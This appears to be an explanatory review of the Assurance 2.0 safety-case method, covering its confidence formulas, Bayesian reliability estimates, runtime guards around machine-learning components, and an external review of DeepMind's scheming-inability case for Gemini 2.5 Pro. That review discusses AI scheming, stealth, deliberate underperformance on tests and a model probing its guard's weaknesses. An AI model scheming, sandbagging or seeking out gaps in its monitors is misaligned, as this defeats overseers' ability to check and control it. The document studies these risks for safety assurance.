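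Bloomfield and Rushby suspected that these methods failed because they used one number to judge both whether an argument was sound and how strong it was. As they had planned, they have now tried the examples on their own method, in the report that introduces the new formulas. For the hazard example, the new method gives 76.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% when that confidence is 0.01%. They add that reviewers would already have rejected the second version as unsound.

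Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to another example is less convincing. If 19 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, the weighted average is still about 95%. They accept that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and rely on reviewers to reject it before anyone calculates a number. That works for a subclaim at 10%, which nobody should accept as true, but it is less clear what reviewers would do with one at 70%.

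Graydon and Holloway also showed that splitting a subclaim can change the result. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but dividing the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would not justify 95% confidence. Weights also solve the problem, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim.

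So the reply has been tried on the critics' examples, but only by the method's own authors. Graydon and Holloway also complained more broadly that people who propose a method usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. The new report does not include either.

Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber studied how practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that quantitative methods gave trustworthy results. Few people in this and similar studies showed much enthusiasm for these methods. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations, used only to supplement review and the search for defeaters, will ease these concerns.

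### From confidence to safety

Confidence that a system has no critical faults is not yet a prediction of how often it will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with Conservative Bayesian Inference. Let *p* be the confidence that the system is fault-free, and *q* the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand, which for an airliner could be a flight. A fault-free system survives every demand, while a faulty one survives *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Therefore:

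survival probability = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is one in 1,000, the probability of surviving 1,000 flights is about 0.94. For 100 million flights it is 0.90, and it never falls below that however long the aircraft type stays in service. If regulators certified ten airliner types with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one to contain a critical fault. So although Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this lower limit might make 90% confidence seem enough for certification, regulators also need some assurance that a faulty type would survive.

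That assurance comes from flights without failure. Nobody knows *q*, so the method assumes the distribution of values that gives the worst prediction. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed that, with *p* above 0.9, the prediction is well above the minimum once the aircraft have safely completed more than a tenth of the flights in question. The gain is modest when *p* is 0.9 and exactly a tenth of the flights are complete, with a worst-case prediction of about 0.93.

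A thousand test flights can support a safety prediction for an aircraft type's first few months, when only a few aircraft are flying, but they are far too few to cover its whole life. Experience from those first months then supports a longer prediction for a larger fleet. If a fault appears, regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 Max in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the 737 Max crashes partly on Boeing's failure to follow established safety practice and on weak oversight, and conclude that the approach cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

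They believe this is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has succeeded, but it was made after the event and depends heavily on *p*. Their original formulas rarely gave a figure as high as 0.9 for a large case, so they expected assessors to reach it by an overall judgement. Experts still have to decide whether a case justifies 90% confidence, because the mathematics only covers what follows from it.

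### Judging the doubts that remain

Assessors set residual doubts aside when they judge soundness. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, this means becoming confident that there are no critical faults by ignoring the objections that might reveal some. They think this is justified only if the risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do, is insignificant. They sort the doubts into four classes:

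- Significant: one doubt alone exceeds the acceptable risk, so the developers must remove or reduce it.
- Minor: one doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be. When static analysis cannot settle a warning and a person has to review it, ten such warnings might be acceptable and 100 might not.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough that the combined risk is acceptable.
- Negligible: even a large number of the doubts would not matter, as with warnings about programming style.

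Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the end. A suspicion that an argument step is wrong can never be among them, because the consequences could be serious. For now, experts use their judgement to set the threshold and classify each doubt. This can be difficult even for routine doubts. For example, a company could measure how often its reviewers wrongly dismiss a warning, but it would struggle to estimate how much harm the missed bugs might do.

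The evaluators then write the sentencing statement. In Bloomfield and Rushby's outline, the evaluators declare that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient for a judgement. They confirm that they understand the system and the decision, and can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim. They also state whether the evidence is sufficient, how they looked for doubts, what evidence could have proved the claim wrong and how they dealt with bias. The statement makes particular people answerable for the decision and gives later investigators a record to check.

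Assessors cannot know that no credible doubt remains. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* states the standard more realistically, requiring that the assessors "cannot imagine" any new information that would change the decision. He accepts that truth would require omniscience and treats indefeasibility as a standard for justification, not knowledge. This answers the philosophical objection, but it means that when to stop looking for doubts depends on what the assessors can imagine. Two competent teams could stop at different points, and neither could prove that it had searched far enough.

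Bloomfield and Rushby similarly concede that nobody can be certain of having found every hazard, so an argument that covers all the known ones shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to keep looking after deployment, and to have a way to investigate new threats quickly and deal with the most significant defeaters first.

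## Using the method on autonomous vehicles and frontier AI

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure a neural network after it has been built, so they want the safety of the whole system to depend as little as possible on its learned parts. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted in the wrong direction, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

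### Engineering the system around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out how engineers make a traditional system such as an autopilot safe:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the crew.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse what could go wrong.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
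6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements.
8. Write an assurance case for the whole process.

Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult because engineers know too little about how the trained model works. Even before those steps, the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that companies build into many products) cannot describe the environment or analyse the hazards, because it does not know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would give that work to whoever builds each application. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

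When engineers have only weak assurance for one component, they can add another to compensate. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose guards, simpler components that check the model's behaviour while the system runs. Engineers can assure some guards by conventional means. Nuclear plants have similar protection, which keeps pressure, temperature and flow within safe limits without measuring everything that happens in the core. Several layers are better than one because one layer may catch what another misses.

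This approach requires someone to define the safe limits, build a guard around the model that enforces them, and give reasons to think that the guard and the model will not fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby also count users, operators and the distribution of updates as parts of the system. In 2024 they found almost none of this in the company and government safety frameworks they examined. Developers mostly tested a model with simulated attacks and then adjusted the model itself, which reminded Bloomfield and Rushby of "the fox guarding the henhouse". The exception was Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to check an AI system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world, but it included only three of their eight steps.

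### Autonomous vehicles

A reactor's guard can use a pressure gauge, but a guard on a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to locate other road users from sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, report that, from the dependability perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of the resulting picture of the world. The guard may therefore miss a pedestrian that the system it checks has also missed. In their longer report, they suggest using different kinds of perception together and dividing driving conditions into small, well-defined domains, but accept that the learned parts will still need some assurance.

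Bloomfield and colleagues published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* in 2021. It offers ready-made arguments about hazard analysis, safety requirements, learned components, safety monitors and changes to a system over time, along with general templates for defeaters. They released the templates for comment, not as a finished case for a vehicle in service. A developer would still have to supply the evidence for a particular car, and evidence about perception would probably be the hardest to find.

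### A case about cyber misuse

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, applies the method to an existing safety case template for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The template's main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the argument relies on detecting new attacks after deployment and taking the model offline. For this part, Barrett and colleagues supposed that the developer would detect any new kind of attack within one day and have the model offline within seven.

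Barrett and colleagues then raised the defeater that real attackers have gone unnoticed for many weeks. They thought this objection would probably stand, and that the argument would then fail. But "for the sake of learning", they assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned only how soon the developer would detect an attack. This let them try the next stage of the method, but the assumption does not fit the claim they were defending, because that claim was specifically about detection within one day.

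Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk of a residual doubt, and could not see how experts would estimate the harm from an attack nobody had foreseen. The method also leaves practitioners to decide how strong the evidence must be and how much confidence is enough to deploy. Car and aircraft manufacturers can consult their industries' standards on how much rigour a given risk requires, but frontier AI developers had no equivalent.

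Barrett and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's original formulas to calculate that each of the seven elements in a small fragment of the case would need 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. The newer formulas may not help much here, because they still multiply the confidence figures for steps that depend on one another, and the developer must detect the attack, revise the safety case and then shut down the model.

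Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities by asking 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts and revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers. This panel had been better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from a forecasting website. It gave seven of eight possible defeaters to the cyber case a probability between 62% and 73%. The results varied little over ten runs, but copies of one model can agree because they share the same mistake.

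### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way. The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second premise, which DeepMind supported with test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

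*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. A DeepMind researcher clarified the case's main claim before they started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

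The reviewers first studied the method and read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. Next they checked the case's scope and logic, modelled the system and worked out ways it could cause severe harm. They then weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

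#### What the case left undefined

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, and in another paper it had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that they could not assess a claim without knowing what it meant, so they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also could not tell exactly what system the claim covered. It might have been the language model alone, or the model with its memory, tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew up their own system model with 11 components, including the people who assign and review the work. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these, the language model. A result for that component might not hold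 for the whole system, because the other components can supply information or abilities that the model lacks.

The wording of the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument because it was not limited to scheming. DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors for four months, but developers want to improve planning and awareness because these make models more useful. The reviewers asked for an explanation of what would make the case expire.

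#### Two counterexamples

DeepMind's argument about stealth depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short comparison between AI systems and employees. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide what they were doing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

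The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while its case was about deliberate deception. That would fairly defend the narrower argument, but not the claim about human oversight or the broad top-level claim.

#### Tests, oversight and the organisation

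The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They developed this objection in one counter-case, arguing that the tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, overlapped with one another and could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. They also argued that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for such a critical decision, just as test flights alone cannot for an airliner.

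Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically check, and employees who are tired or short of time may trust the systems too readily. The remaining counter-case is about the company itself. Aviation and nuclear regulators look beyond product tests, and the reviewers likewise wanted evidence about DeepMind's processes, safety culture and control of changes to its models.

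DeepMind listed several objections to its own case but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers therefore considered the case incomplete. Their paper includes no reply from DeepMind, and the company does not appear to have published one.

### How much credit belongs to Assurance 2.0

The review raised concerns relevant to deciding whether to deploy the model, especially about the boundaries of the system and the meaning of "severe harm". It is hard to tell how many of these concerns came from using Assurance 2.0. Many had already come up as "initial doubts" when the team first read the case, before the structured analysis, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted problems more readily. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so their first reading does not show what they would have found without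 it.

The reviewers also left some good points from that first reading out of their structured work. For instance, they had noticed that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. They returned to this only at the end, and said they might have developed it with more time.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence with confirmation measures valued having to look at it from several angles, but reported that the outputs "were not directly useful". They rated the evidence in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests were not independent of one another. The reviewers hardly used other parts of Assurance 2.0. DeepMind had cited no external theories for them to check, and they did not calculate confidence because the argument was not yet sound.

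No second team reviewed the same case using another method. The evaluation organisation METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but these were different documents, and METR had more contact with the developer. The reviewers were also not independent of the method. Bloomfield was a co-author and helped design the review, and Stephen Barrett led both this project and the cyber-misuse study.

The standard they applied may also have been too strict for the document. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, but they judged it as support for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company. They added that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing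 information instead of spending months filling it in themselves.

### Whether the science exists

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use safety engineering to identify limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have written for frontier AI. Some people in AI safety think safety engineering is the wrong model, because engineers usually deal with complicated systems made of parts they understand, while the parts of a large language model are hard to understand and the model might act against the people testing it. They think researchers first need a science that can predict how a trained model will behave, because without one a well-organised argument may only make guesses look more reliable.

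Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. In their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, they say that current assurance methods "lack theories that would allow behaviours to be adequately assured". They also accept that foundation models are difficult to fit into the traditional process. They would probably answer that engineers don't have to understand a component fully if they avoid relying on it. Engineers can limit what the component can do, guard it and plan for recovery when something goes wrong. If the evidence is still too weak, evaluators can declare the case insufficient, which is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy.

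This answer is most convincing for narrow uses with measurable limits, such as keeping a reactor's temperature within a safe range. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that writes software and gives advice. A simple guard could block access to certain tools, but it could not recognise every harmful piece of code or misleading answer. A guard that could do so would probably need machine learning, and engineers would then have to assure the guard too. A model that was trying to cause harm would be even harder to guard against, since it might look for the guard's weaknesses.

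### Who has adopted the method

There is little evidence that developers or regulators have adopted Assurance 2.0. Stroud, who works at Adelard, lists recent guidance for British government and nuclear bodies, including an April 2026 report on machine learning for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, but does not say that any of it requires Assurance 2.0. The regulator's website also carries Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), but this does not commit the regulator to Adelard's method. The project to adapt Assurance 2.0 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closer to adoption, though it does not show that the commission requires the method.

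Outsiders carried out both the cyber-misuse study and the DeepMind review, so neither shows an AI company using Assurance 2.0 on its own model. Few specialists seem to know about the method. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom no more than two mentioned it.
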